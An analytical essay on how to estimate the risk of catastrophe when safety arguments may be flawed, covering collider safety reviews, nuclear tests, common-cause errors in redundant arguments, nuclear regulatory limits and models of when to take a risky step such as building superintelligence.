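Critics on the other side say that a claim does not deserve a noticeable probability merely because nobody can rule it out. The philosopher David Thorstad argues this in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He is criticizing longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority, rather than arguments about collider safety. He especially disputes the claim that humanity's extinction risk is very high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there for a very long time. When critics call this claim poorly supported, some longtermists reply that even a 1 per cent chance that it is true makes the stakes enormous. Thorstad calls this reply the nontrivial probability gambit.

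He objects first that anyone can invent claims with high stakes, such as a future in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He thinks the sensible response is to argue that this is implausible, and he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He also points out that low probabilities are normal. The probabilities of claims that cannot be true together add up to at most one, so at most a hundred of them can have a 1 per cent chance each, and there are countless rival claims about the far future. Finally, the gambit gets weaker each time it is repeated, because every doubtful premise given a 1 per cent chance divides the expected value by a hundred.

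Richard Yetter-Chappell, a philosopher whom Thorstad criticises, replied under a copy of the post. He said Thorstad had misread him and that his 1 per cent figure illustrated how expected value works. He also thought reasonable people can disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so neither side may treat its own starting point as the default and demand that the other provide all the arguments.

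Thorstad's objection applies to part of the case made by Ord and his co-authors. Their figure of one in a thousand for the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is an illustration, and ignorance supports it no better than one in a million. Thorstad's point about rival claims has less force here. A claim about a strangelet of a particular mass and charge has countless rivals, but the claim that an experiment will destroy the Earth has only one, that it will not. The broader claim could come true in many ways, including some that nobody has described.

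So neither side's estimate of this probability should be believed by default. The people who want to run the experiment do have a special burden of proof, but it comes from the decision to go ahead. They need the probability to be low to justify that decision, and most of the people who would bear the risk have not been asked.

### Building an estimate from the mechanism

One way to estimate this probability is to ask how plausible the mechanism would look to somebody who had never seen the safety argument. A disaster that needs new laws of nature would start with a much lower probability than one that needs an unusual arrangement of known particles. Strangelets were fairly plausible by this standard. Kent quotes a July 1999 description of strangelet production at RHIC as "a speculative but quite respectable possibility", although it presumably referred to positively charged strangelets,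 which would not consume the Earth.

Busza and his colleagues listed four conditions that must all hold for strangelets to cause a disaster at RHIC: stability in bulk, stability in small lumps, production in a collision and negative charge. Suppose a reader who has lost confidence in the safety argument gives each condition a one-in-ten chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is one in 10,000. With a chance of one in a hundred each, it is one in 100 million. Thorstad's point about repeated concessions therefore supports the physicists here.

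But the conditions are probably not independent. If physicists had underestimated how tightly strange matter binds, it would be more likely to be stable in bulk, and small lumps would be more likely to last as well. If the first condition has a one-in-ten chance, and each of the other three has an even chance once the first holds, the probability that all four hold is one in 80.

| Chances given to the four conditions | Risk if flawed | Flaw term, if 1 argument in 1,000 is flawed |
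|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 each, independent | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 billion |
| 1 in 10 each, independent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10 for the first, then 1 in 2 for each of the others | 1 in 80 | 1 in 80,000 |

The estimates in the table differ by a factor of more than a million, although each row uses numbers a careful person might choose. With 6 billion people alive, the top row gives fewer than 0.1 expected deaths and the bottom row gives 75,000. Counting conditions therefore helps only if someone can also estimate how much a single mistake would affect several of them.

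The method is also weak because it covers only mechanisms that somebody has thought of. Sandberg suggests a partial remedy in *My adventures in demonology* (2017), another post on his blog. An analyst can start from the destruction of the world and work backwards, asking at each step what would have to happen just before. This covers more possibilities than following one feared chain of events forwards, and one result may rule out a whole group of them. For example, the argument that old white dwarfs would not have survived fast-growing black holes applies however the holes formed. Sandberg admits that some risks are too peculiar for any general method to catch.

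### Errors that mattered and errors that did not

The record of past mistakes might show how often a flaw leads to harm. Two of the best-known mistakes point in opposite directions.

The Brookhaven reviewers overlooked the survivor effect. Ord and his co-authors stress that RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the omission. The corrected bound on the risk was still tiny, even on Kent's less generous reading. But in the Castle Bravo test, the designers' mistake about lithium affected the outcome and probably increased the islanders' radiation doses.

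Overlooking the survivor effect was an error in interpreting evidence, and physicists learned nothing new about collisions between gold nuclei by correcting it. The lithium error concerned the device itself, because the designers had underestimated a reaction that added to the yield they were predicting. Finding that a safety argument left out a physical process can directly raise the estimated danger.

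The risk if the argument is wrong also depends on whether the hazard is known to exist. The planners knew that Bravo would produce a vast amount of radioactive debris, and argued only that it would stay away from people. Once that argument failed, harm was very likely. In the collider cases, the harmful object may not exist. Even if an argument about its behaviour fails, there can be no disaster unless the object exists and the machine makes it. The risk if the argument is wrong should therefore be high for arguments about containing a known hazard, and much lower for arguments about a speculative one.

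The record is not enough to estimate this probability, however. Suppose we count four flawed arguments about colliders: the Moon argument, the supernova argument, the survival argument against vacuum decay, and the early assurances about black holes. No disaster followed any of them. But if each flaw had an even chance of causing disaster, all four would still be harmless about 6 per cent of the time, so the record does not firmly exclude even a probability of one in two. The survivor effect weakens the evidence further, since nobody would be left to count a flaw that had destroyed the Earth. The better-known cases from engineering are biased the other way, toward disaster, because people remember harmful errors more readily than harmless ones.

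### Dropping a pencil

If nobody can prove that an action is safe, and even a tiny chance of destroying the world is unacceptable, the argument seems to forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and his co-authors reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The expected losses from dropping it and not dropping it are therefore equal and cancel.

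The reply works because a decision depends on how much an action adds to the risk:

added risk = P(X if people act) − P(X if they refrain)

For the pencil, both terms are unknown, but nobody has a reason to think one is larger than the other. For RHIC, physicists had a specific theory in which collisions make strangelets that consume planets, but no theory in which not colliding gold nuclei destroys the Earth.

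Sandberg tests whether any mechanism, however far-fetched, upsets the balance, using the risk that somebody will summon an army of demons. He thinks it wrong to give this a probability of exactly zero, because no evidence could then change one's mind, not even seeing a demon army. A sceptic would choose a tiny probability instead. But many people believe in demons, and the sceptic should admit that they might know something. If the sceptic moves just 1 per cent of the way from near zero towards the view of people who are certain, the sceptic's probability rises to about 1 per cent, which is too high to ignore.

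Sandberg considers several replies a sceptic could make. One is that the believers have almost no chance of being right, but that is a bold claim about any common belief. Another is that the belief comes from faulty reasoning. Sandberg thinks this helps, although people misjudge each other's reasoning too. He finds the lack of smaller incidents more persuasive, because if summoning worked, somebody should have filmed an individual success. In any case, few believers think that humans could bring about the end of the world in this way.

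He also looks for a probability below which people may safely ignore a risk, but finds no obvious threshold. A risk of one in ten billion would mean less than one expected death among people alive today. Counting the more than 10⁴⁶ future lives that Bostrom thinks possible lowers the threshold to 10⁻⁴⁶.

The demon story upsets the balance of risks only if the evidence favours it over its opposite. Somebody could just as easily claim that the rituals keep the demons out and that giving them up is dangerous. Thorstad makes the same point about Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Someone can always imagine another god who punishes believers. Naming a mechanism therefore adds very little to the estimated risk of acting. Theoretical or experimental support adds more, in proportion to its strength. In the discussion of Thorstad's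 post, David Mathers gave two signs that distinguish an invented claim from a serious one. The carol story is far more specific than the claim Thorstad compares it with, and nobody has actually argued for it.

The pencil reply is less convincing about dangers that nobody has identified. People have dropped objects throughout history, so dropping another one creates no new conditions. Running an experiment designed to create conditions that are rare or absent in nature seems somewhat more likely to bring unknown dangers than not running it, even without a known mechanism, though nobody knows by how much. Kent acknowledges that the possible benefits of research are a reason to go ahead, but notes that one can equally imagine unforeseen harms.

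Ord and his co-authors also say that their method could give wrong answers only if decision theory itself were flawed. This claims too much, because someone can apply a correct theory to a badly chosen probability and get a bad answer.

Kent considered a similar complaint, that strict limits on catastrophic risk would halt progress, and thought it defeatist. If a consistent policy proved impossible to apply, people would have to reconsider it, but he saw no need to worry until someone identified specific cases where it caused trouble.

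### Turning the argument on itself

Ord and his co-authors accept that their own argument about flawed arguments may be flawed, but say this makes little difference. Even a reader who gives 90 per cent weight to the experts' estimate of one in a billion, and only 10 per cent to the method's one in a million, ends up at about one in ten million, a hundred times the experts' figure. They conclude that even serious doubt about their method should change its estimate by no more than a factor of ten.

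The factor of ten is correct for a reader who is 90 per cent doubtful. But the hundredfold increase depends on the figure of one in a million, which assumes that the risk of disaster is one in a thousand if the argument is flawed. A critic who disputes that assumption will not accept the result. The table repeats the calculation with three values for that risk, keeping the probability of a flaw at one in a thousand.

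| Risk if flawed | Total risk by the formula | Estimate of a reader who is 90% doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 1.1 in a billion |

In the last row, the doubtful reader's estimate is almost the same as the experts' original estimate. The reply shows that if there is a modest chance that a large correction is needed, the estimate should change a lot, but it does not show that the correction is large.

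It also treats the method as a single thing to believe or doubt. The formula is a theorem of probability, so hardly anybody would give it a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, but the values that people put into it are open to real doubt. Thorstad could object that the remaining 10 per cent is an example of his gambit, which is giving a noticeable probability to a disputed claim without arguing for it.

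The same reasoning works better when a reader applies it to the disputed number, the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed. A reader who is unsure of that risk should average its possible values, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. Suppose a reader is 99 per cent sure that the physicists are correct and the risk is one in a million, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is one in ten. The average is about one in a thousand, the figure that Ord and his co-authors chose for illustration, and nearly all of it comes from the high value. Even a one in 100,000 chance of the high value would raise the average from one in a million to about two in a million.

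Whether 1 per cent is too high depends on the case. If the four strangelet conditions are independent, each would need to be about 56 per cent likely for all four to have a one in ten chance of holding. Physicists would have to be badly wrong about strange matter for the conditions to be that likely. Most would probably put the chance of such a mistake below 1 per cent, even after learning that a safety review contained a serious error. To put that chance below one in 100,000, they would need to be almost as confident in the theory after learning of the error as they were before.

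## Can more preparation keep lowering the remaining risk?

More preparation usually lowers the remaining risk, but the gains shrink quickly if the new work relies on the same assumptions as the old. In principle, the risk could stop falling. Nobody has shown that this happened with Trinity, Castle Bravo or the colliders, although in each case a gap in the safety argument remained for years.

Ord and colleagues expected a lot from further work. Write A₁ and A₂ for the events that a first and a second safety argument are sound. Then the chance that both are flawed is lower than the chance that the first one is:

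P(¬A₁ and ¬A₂) < P(¬A₁)

This holds for almost any second argument, because it requires only some chance that the second is sound when the first is not. How much lower the left-hand side is depends on how independent the arguments are. Ord and his co-authors recommended having other people repeat the calculations and deriving the same probability from different theories and models. They also suggested a "blue" team to assess the risk and a "red" team of devil's advocates to look for danger, with repeated rounds of mutual criticism. They wrote that such methods could often cut the probability of error "by several orders of magnitude", but they did not work out an example.

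### Errors that two arguments share

If safety arguments are independent, adding more of them lowers the chance that all of them are flawed. Two arguments that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed will both be flawed one time in a million, and three will all be flawed one time in a billion. Enough separate teams could push this probability below any chosen level.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each argument's failures come from an error that the two have in common. Write q for the chance that one argument is flawed and β for the share of its failures that come from the common error. Then:

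P(both flawed) = βq + [(1 − β)q]²

If q is one in a thousand and β is 5 per cent, the first term is 5 in 100,000 and the second is about 0.09 in 100,000. Adding more arguments of the same kind shrinks only the second term, which is already negligible.

| Share of failures from a common error | Two arguments, both flawed | Three arguments, all flawed | Any number of arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | approaches zero |
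| 1% | 1.1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 5.1 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| 20% | 20 in 100,000 | 20 in 100,000 | 20 in 100,000 |

Engineers use the same calculation for duplicated equipment and call it the beta model. IGEM, the professional institution of British gas engineers, applies the basic version to simple systems that need only one of two parts to work. With three or more arguments, the model overestimates the risk, because an error might affect two of them but not the third.

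Nobody has measured β for safety arguments, and 5 per cent is only an illustration. But even if β were 1 per cent, two arguments would both be flawed about eleven times as often as if they were independent.

Ord and his co-authors used an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths for the Large Hadron Collider. A single safety argument with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw meets that limit only if the risk of disaster given a flaw is below 1 in 6,500. With two independent arguments, each with the same chance of a flaw, the risk of disaster if both are flawed could be as high as about 15 per cent. If 5 per cent of their flaws are shared, that risk must be below about 0.3 per cent.

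The benefit may be smaller still, because a second argument mainly removes the less dangerous errors. Most one-off mistakes are slips that leave the danger as remote as before, whereas an error that two teams share is more likely to be a misunderstanding of the physics. If a one-off mistake carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster and a shared one carries 1 in 100, the flaw term is about 6 in 10 million with one argument. Adding a second argument cuts the probability of a flaw twentyfold but lowers the flaw term only to 5 in 10 million.

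A new safety argument can share the weaknesses of the arguments it builds on. Kent, for example, proposed combining the Moon and supernova arguments about strangelets. If collisions can produce dangerous strangelets, cosmic rays should make them on asteroids, some of which fall into stars, and the strangelets would make those stars explode. The combined argument would give tighter bounds and cover strangelets of either charge. But Kent noted that it assumes other solar systems resemble ours, and that the possible flaws in the supernova argument apply to it too.

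A common error could create a fixed floor in this way, but only if it affected every argument anyone could make and no check ever found it. The 5 in 100,000 in the table is a limit on how far more arguments of the same kind can lower the risk. A measurement that exposed the common error would lower that limit.

### Combining tests and proofs

Reliability engineers face this problem whenever they have to show that a computer-controlled safety system will work. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studies a claim that such a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, or occasions when it has to act. One argument, or "leg", supporting the claim is a long series of tests without a failure, and the other is verification, a logical check that the program does what its specification requires.

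The testing leg relies on an "oracle" to decide whether the program's response was right, and the oracle may be wrong. The verification leg is worthless if the specification is wrong. The two doubts are probably linked, since someone who misunderstood what the system should do may have written both the oracle and the specification.

Littlewood and Wright built a probability model of these links and calculated the remaining "doubt", the probability that the claim was false. In one example, each leg alone left a doubt of 12 per cent. Together they left 4.5 per cent, about three times the 1.4 per cent given by multiplying the two doubts. The example used 4,602 tests, which would justify 99 per cent confidence with an infallible oracle and simpler starting assumptions.

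The link between doubt about the specification and doubt about the oracle can matter more than anything else in the model. In another example, the specification has an 80 per cent chance of being right and the verification itself never errs. The doubt left by both legs is 0.02 per cent if the oracle is right whenever the specification is wrong, but 9.8 per cent, over 400 times as much, if the oracle is wrong whenever the specification is wrong.

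Littlewood and Wright also found that favourable evidence can lower confidence. In their example, an expert starts out 80 per cent confident in the claim. The expert's confidence rises to 99.96 per cent after 10,006 tests without a failure, then drops to 96.7 per cent when the program also passes verification.

The expert's starting beliefs explain this odd result. Even with a correct specification, the expert gives the program only about a 1 per cent chance of being perfect, and believes that verification would reject nearly every imperfect program. A pass is therefore unlikely if the specification is right, but is assumed in the model to be certain if the specification is wrong. As a result, a pass raises the chance of a wrong specification from about 0.03 per cent to nearly 4 per cent. In this example a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, and a wrong oracle never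 reports a failure, so the expert can no longer rely on the tests either.

Littlewood and Wright doubted that real experts would hold some of these beliefs, and left open whether the effect occurs in practice. They found no case in which adding successful tests to a successful verification lowered confidence. They also warned that even their very simplified model was hard to understand, and that someone who put numbers into a larger one could easily place unwarranted trust in the results.

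A similar effect occurred before Castle Bravo, when the planners took the small amount of fallout measured after Ivy Mike as reassuring, although the monitors had probably missed most of it. In Littlewood and Wright's terms, the monitoring was a faulty oracle, and the planners took its low reading as a successful test.

The survivor effect is an extreme case of the same fault. If cosmic-ray collisions are used to test whether vacuum decay can happen, the test can never show that it does, because nobody would survive to observe it.

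### How much reliability can anyone claim?

Testing has a limit of its own, which follows from the rarity of the failures it is meant to exclude. To be 99 per cent confident that a system fails less often than a given rate, engineers need roughly this many hours of running without a failure:

hours = 4.6 ÷ failure rate per hour

Some safety-critical systems have to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing that by testing, with 99% confidence, would take 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years (4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100). With 1,000 copies running side by side it would still take more than 500 years, and a single failure or change of design would restart the count.

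That requirement prompted Littlewood and Strigini to write *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They found that the reliability people demand from critical software is often at or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that developers do not usually demonstrate rigorously that they have achieved it. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues wrote of "the inevitability of uncertainty" in safety claims and expected expert judgement to remain part of them.

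A single cause, such as a fire or a design error, can disable several parts of a system at once, which is called common cause failure. In *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says operators should generally not claim that a system will fail this way less than once in 100,000 demands. For complex or novel systems, ONR suggests a higher minimum, such as once in 10,000 or once in 1,000 demands.

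ONR calls one in 100,000 its judgement of the best limit that currently available data and methods can reasonably support for a simple system. Better data and analysis might justify a stronger claim in exceptional circumstances, and ONR would consider one. The cap therefore limits how much reliability can be shown at a given time, and the equipment itself could be more reliable.

Operators who need more reliability than the cap allows have to add a second, independent safety measure. ONR wants the two to differ, for instance in their working principles, manufacturers and design teams. Two measures that each fail once in 100,000 demands would together fail once in 10 billion if they were fully independent, but someone still has to check whether a single cause could disable both.

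In the beta model, the cap corresponds to a fairly small share of common failures. If one component fails once in 1,000 demands, a limit of one in 100,000 for any number of copies implies that 1 per cent of its failures are shared. A limit of one in 10,000 implies 10 per cent, and at one in 1,000 the extra copies bring no benefit. Although safety arguments differ from pumps and valves, an argument about an unprecedented experiment has more in common with a novel system than with a simple one, which is a reason to think that 5 per cent may be too low for colliders or a first nuclear test.

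ONR is revising its principles. Comments closed on 18 September, and ONR aims to publish the final version in December (*Safety assessment principles consultation 2026*, 2026). The draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* gives no figure in its principle on common cause failure, but the reasoning is the same. The possibility of a common cause limits reliability, however many duplicate systems there are.

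### What each check catches

Scientists can check a safety argument in several ways, and each suits some errors better than others.

| Check | Errors it catches well | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculation | slips in arithmetic, wrong units | anything the model leaves out |
| New measurements | wrong input values | processes that nobody thinks to measure |
| Small-scale tests | missing processes that also occur at small scale | effects that begin only at full scale |
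| Red teams | hidden assumptions, overstated conclusions | assumptions that both teams make |
| Outsiders with no stake | bias towards the hoped-for answer, neglected questions | technical errors they lack the training to see |

Ord and colleagues think independent replication is the best way to remove many errors. It works only if the second team doesn't use the same tools as the first. They mention a fault in Intel's Pentium chip, made public in 1994, that affected 3 to 5 million processors. Two teams that ran the same calculation on those chips could have agreed on a wrong answer. In another of their examples, one data-processing mistake produced mirror images of the true protein structures and led to the retraction of five prominent papers.

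New measurements remove doubts about the numbers that go into a calculation. The physicists of 1946 had no data on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and experimenters at Oak Ridge supplied them a few years later. But a measurement covers only the conditions under which it was made. ONR's draft principles tell operators to identify the range over which their data hold and not to go beyond it without justification, which an unprecedented experiment usually has to do.

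Small-scale tests can reveal a process that the designers left out, if it also happens at small scale. When a safety argument also predicts how often smaller accidents happen, Ord and his co-authors suggest comparing that prediction with the record. ONR's 2014 principles call for testing a new plant in stages, with as many tests as possible done before any radioactive material arrives. ONR also wants these tests to confirm that errors are absent, not to be the main way of finding them.

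Scaling up from small tests can mislead, as it did when Navy scientists used a Nevada test to predict Bravo's fallout. Some feared events have no small version to test, since a collider running below the energy needed to make black holes produces none, and vacuum decay either starts or does not. Plaga's proposal to raise the LHC's energy in steps would have helped only if the first dangerous objects had given some warning.

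Kent described the use of opposed teams and offered his own paper on strangelets as a contrarian contribution. Although the Brookhaven reviewers had already revised their report after earlier criticism, he still found assumptions they had not defended. But Kent is a physicist like the reviewers, and opponents with similar training are likely to take the same things for granted.

People from other fields have sometimes done better. The philosopher Bostrom published the survivor effect with Tegmark in 2005. A query from Johnson, a legal scholar, led Kent to find that he had doubled one of the Brookhaven bounds. Outsiders have limits, though. Bridgman, who wrote to Bethe about the underwater bomb test, knew too little nuclear physics to check the calculation. For some complex items without reliability data, ONR asks for an independent outside assessment and a review of precedents.

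### What gets past every check

All five checks can miss an unknown process or an assumption that everyone shares. Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age had both problems. Repeating his arithmetic would have confirmed his result. Better measurements of the Sun's mass and heat would have changed the answer only slightly, and a laboratory test of hot gas would have shown nothing unusual. A red team of Victorian physicists would not have known about nuclear fusion either.

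Shared assumptions can persist even when the evidence against them is easy to see. Biologists repeated the wrong count of human chromosomes for more than 30 years, although they could look at the cells themselves. The Brookhaven reviewers knew that dead people cannot observe anything, but had not applied this to their own evidence.

These errors differ in how long they could have lasted. Nobody in Kelvin's time could have found the Sun's source of energy by thinking harder about the Sun. An error of that kind stays hidden until somebody makes a discovery, perhaps in an unrelated field. Overlooking the survivor effect was a different kind of error, because anybody could have noticed the effect in 1999 without new data. An oversight like that has some chance of being found every year that people keep looking.

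### When more work adds errors

Extra work can also introduce mistakes, because each new step in a chain of reasoning could be wrong. The danger is much greater when the new work lengthens an existing argument than when it forms a separate one. Giddings and Mangano added separate arguments, each of which matters only if the one before it fails. A team that spends another year refining a single calculation may end up with a more precise answer that is less likely to be right.

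Suppose that each year's work adds new errors with a total probability of 0.1 per cent, and that checking catches a fifth of existing errors. The probability of a flaw then moves towards 0.5 per cent, where new errors balance those removed. It falls if it starts at 1 per cent and rises if it starts at 0.3 per cent. This floor exists even if every error is discoverable. The team can lower it by introducing fewer errors or catching more of them, so it is not fixed in the sense of the strong claim.

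Similarly, ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), a guide for inspectors, warns that adding more duplicate equipment does not raise a system's reliability indefinitely. For example, a second pressure-relief valve protects against the first one sticking shut, but more valves also mean more chances that one opens when it should not. Software that has outlived its purpose can also cause failures. Ord and his co-authors cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded in June 1996 after a leftover piece of code set off a cascade of failures.

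Safety documents also grow. Nuclear operators in Britain must write a safety case, the body of documents justifying that a plant is safe, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects them to review it at least every ten years. In 2026 ONR began a reset of these documents. *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) quotes ONR's deputy director Colin Tait, who described the aim as restoring safety cases "to their original purpose – a practical tool" for managing risk. His concern was usefulness, but people are also less likely to notice a mistake in a safety case that few can follow.

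For computer-based safety systems, ONR expects operators to present several lines of argument, because the technology is too complex for traditional reliability assessment. Somebody must then judge how much those lines depend on each other, and Littlewood and Wright found that this judgement can also be wrong.

### Fixed, falling or waiting for a discovery

Whether more time reduces the risk from a shared error depends on whether anybody can find the error. Suppose a safety argument has a 50 in a million chance of containing a shared error, and people search for one every year without success. The table shows the remaining probability of an error, in millionths, under four assumptions.

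| Assumption | At the start | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can ever find it | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Each year's search has a 5% chance of finding it | 50 | 39 | 30 | 18 | 4 |
| The same, but a tenth of such errors are undiscoverable | 50 | 40 | 32 | 21 | 8 |
| A discovery in year 15 rules out 99% of such errors | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second and third rows are hard to tell apart for decades. People cannot observe these probabilities directly, and even if they could, they could not tell from 20 years of steady improvement whether there was a fixed floor. Nor could they conclude from ten flat years that the risk had reached one, since the last row is also flat until the discovery.

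There is some evidence that the remaining risk declines slowly. Critics found loopholes in the Brookhaven reviews within a year, and the survivor effect came to light after about six years. Kent corrected his own doubled bound more than a decade after publishing it. Such errors are hard to spot but can be found. The sample is tiny, though, and includes only errors that someone found.

The larger improvements came from new measurements or new ideas. Oak Ridge's nitrogen data replaced a guess, and Weaver and Wood's general analysis in 1979 covered kinds of burning that the 1946 calculation had not. Before the LHC began colliding heavy ions, experiments at Brookhaven had tested how such collisions behave. The study of white dwarfs gave physicists a reason to dismiss fast-growing black holes without relying on Hawking's theory.

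Discoveries and new ideas can also raise the justified estimate of a risk. Models with extra dimensions weakened the 1999 reassurance about black holes, until arguments based on black hole decay, electric charge and the survival of stars replaced it. The justified estimate of the risk from collider black holes therefore rose and then fell steeply.

There is no comparable evidence for a fixed floor. ONR's cap is the closest practical example, and ONR accepts that better data could move it. A fixed floor is most plausible for a hazard that begins only at full scale, under conditions that do not occur in nature, and that leaves no survivors to report it. Vacuum decay in a collider far more powerful than the LHC might qualify, if the most energetic cosmic rays turn out to be iron nuclei and so provide little evidence about such collisions. Small tests and observations of the sky would then reveal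 little, and only better theory could reduce the doubt. Physicists might find that theory, but they could not know beforehand how long it would take.

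## What does a lasting minimum risk do to the case for waiting?

A lasting minimum risk reduces how long it is worth waiting, because waiting cannot remove that part of the danger. It can also affect whether people should take a dangerous step at all. Which effect matters more depends on the size of this minimum risk and on what the step would achieve if it went well.

Delay has a drawback when the step would protect people from other dangers. The usual example is superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a system might destroy humanity, but if it did not, it might help prevent wars and pandemics that could kill people while they waited for a safer version. Longer preparation lowers the risk from the system but leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer.

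### The best date to go ahead

Binder published a very simple model of this choice in 2021, which Bostrom summarises in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Suppose that people run a constant yearly chance h of a disaster from other causes that would end humanity. This is the background hazard. If they take the step after t years, it destroys them with probability r(t), the risk curve. If it goes well, it removes the background hazard for good. The chance of coming through both the wait and the step is:

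S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − r(t))

Here e^(−ht) is the chance of surviving the wait, and 1 − r(t) is the chance that the step goes well. Another year of preparation is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by a larger percentage than the hazard lowers the chance of survival. The best time to take the step is when the two rates are equal.

Suppose the risk starts at r0 and preparation reduces it at a steady proportional rate k, so that r(t) = r0 e^(−kt). People should then go ahead when the remaining risk has fallen to h ÷ (k + h), where h is the yearly rate of disasters from other causes. If k = 0.1, the risk falls by just under 10 per cent a year, and if h = 0.001, a disaster from other causes happens about once in a thousand years. The acceptable risk is then about 1 per cent, and a starting risk of 20 per cent takes about 30 years to fall to that level.

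These values are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the hazard is 1 per cent a year, the best wait falls to about 8 years and the acceptable risk rises to 9 per cent. A government that feared for its own survival might assume a hazard that high. It would then go ahead sooner than humanity as a whole should, and impose a larger risk on everybody.

### A risk curve that stops falling

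Now suppose that preparation can never push the risk below a floor f. The risk curve becomes:

r(t) = f + (r0 − f) e^(−kt)

Only the part of the risk above the floor shrinks. Putting this curve into S(t) and setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best date:

k (r0 − f) e^(−kt) = h (1 − r(t))

The left side is the rate at which preparation removes risk. The right side is the rate at which the background hazard uses up the chance of success. Solving for t gives:

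t* = (1/k) ln[(r0 − f)(k + h) ÷ (h(1 − f))]

If t* is negative, the best date is now. The table again uses a starting risk of 20 per cent, k = 0.1 and h = 0.001 a year.

| Floor | Best wait | Risk at that date | Chance of coming through |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30 years | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 years | 1.1% | 96.0% |
| 5% | 28 years | 5.9% | 91.5% |
| 15% | 18 years | 15.8% | 82.7% |
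| 19% | 2 years | 19.8% | 80.0% |

Going ahead immediately gives an 80 per cent chance in every row. With no floor, waiting raises that chance by 16 percentage points. With a floor of 19 per cent, waiting raises it by only about 0.02 points, because preparation can remove only one point of risk. If the floor is above 19.2 per cent, no wait is worthwhile.

So a danger that is harder to reduce becomes a reason to go ahead sooner. This counterintuitive result follows from the assumption that the background hazard never goes away unless the step succeeds. Under that assumption, anyone who refuses to take the step will eventually die of something else, so even a poor chance of success is better than none. The conclusion would no longer follow if people could lower the hazard in some other way.

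A floor of one in a thousand brings the best date forward by only about 15 days in 30 years. A floor of one in a million, the value Ord and his co-authors chose for the flaw term in their example, brings it forward by about 20 minutes. Doubling the background hazard to 2 in 1,000 a year shortens the wait by almost seven years. The best date therefore depends much more on the hazard and the speed of preparation than on a small floor.

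People may not know whether the risk has a floor, and they could not find out from two decades of steady improvement. They can still use the model by averaging the floors they think possible, because the chance of survival is proportional to 1 − r(t). Somebody who gives even odds to no floor and to a floor of 15 per cent should plan for a floor of 7.5 per cent and wait about 26 years. They can change the plan if they learn more in the meantime.

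### Whether to go ahead at all

In Binder's model people should always take the step eventually, whatever the floor, because success removes every other danger. Many dangerous steps do nothing of the kind. Write m0 for the yearly hazard without the step and m1 for the hazard after a successful one. The expected time until disaster is 1/m0 without the step. Taking it at a moment when its own risk is r changes this to (1 − r)/m1, which is longer only if:

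r < 1 − m1/m0

Bostrom derives the same rule for the life expectancy of individuals. Preparation cannot push r below the floor f, so no date satisfies the rule if f is larger than 1 − m1/m0.

A particle collider protects nobody from war or disease, so m1 equals m0 and the right-hand side is zero. If survival is all that counts, any minimum risk above zero rules the collider out. The case for building one must therefore rest on what physicists would learn from it, and whether that knowledge justifies the collider depends on the size of the remaining risk. With 8 billion people alive, a risk of one in a thousand means 8 million expected deaths, and one in a million means 8,000. Kent's standard for acceptable risk would forbid both.

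Waiting also does little harm in the collider cases, apart from delaying research. RHIC would not have removed any danger, so reviewers could have spent years more on it without leaving anybody exposed. Trinity was different because the war was killing people every day, but nuclear weapons then added a lasting hazard. Model errors of the size discussed for these experiments can therefore change the decision on whether to go ahead when everybody's life is at stake, but they barely change the best date for a step that people have good reason to take.

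### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom argues that superintelligence is a protective step. He counts only the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Critics have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but he prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die during surgery, but will die soon without treatment. A later operation may be safer, but the patient may not live to have it.

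His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With a successful superintelligence, medicine would hold everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Immediate launch raises life expectancy if its risk x satisfies:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33 per cent. A minimum risk of one in a thousand changes neither answer.

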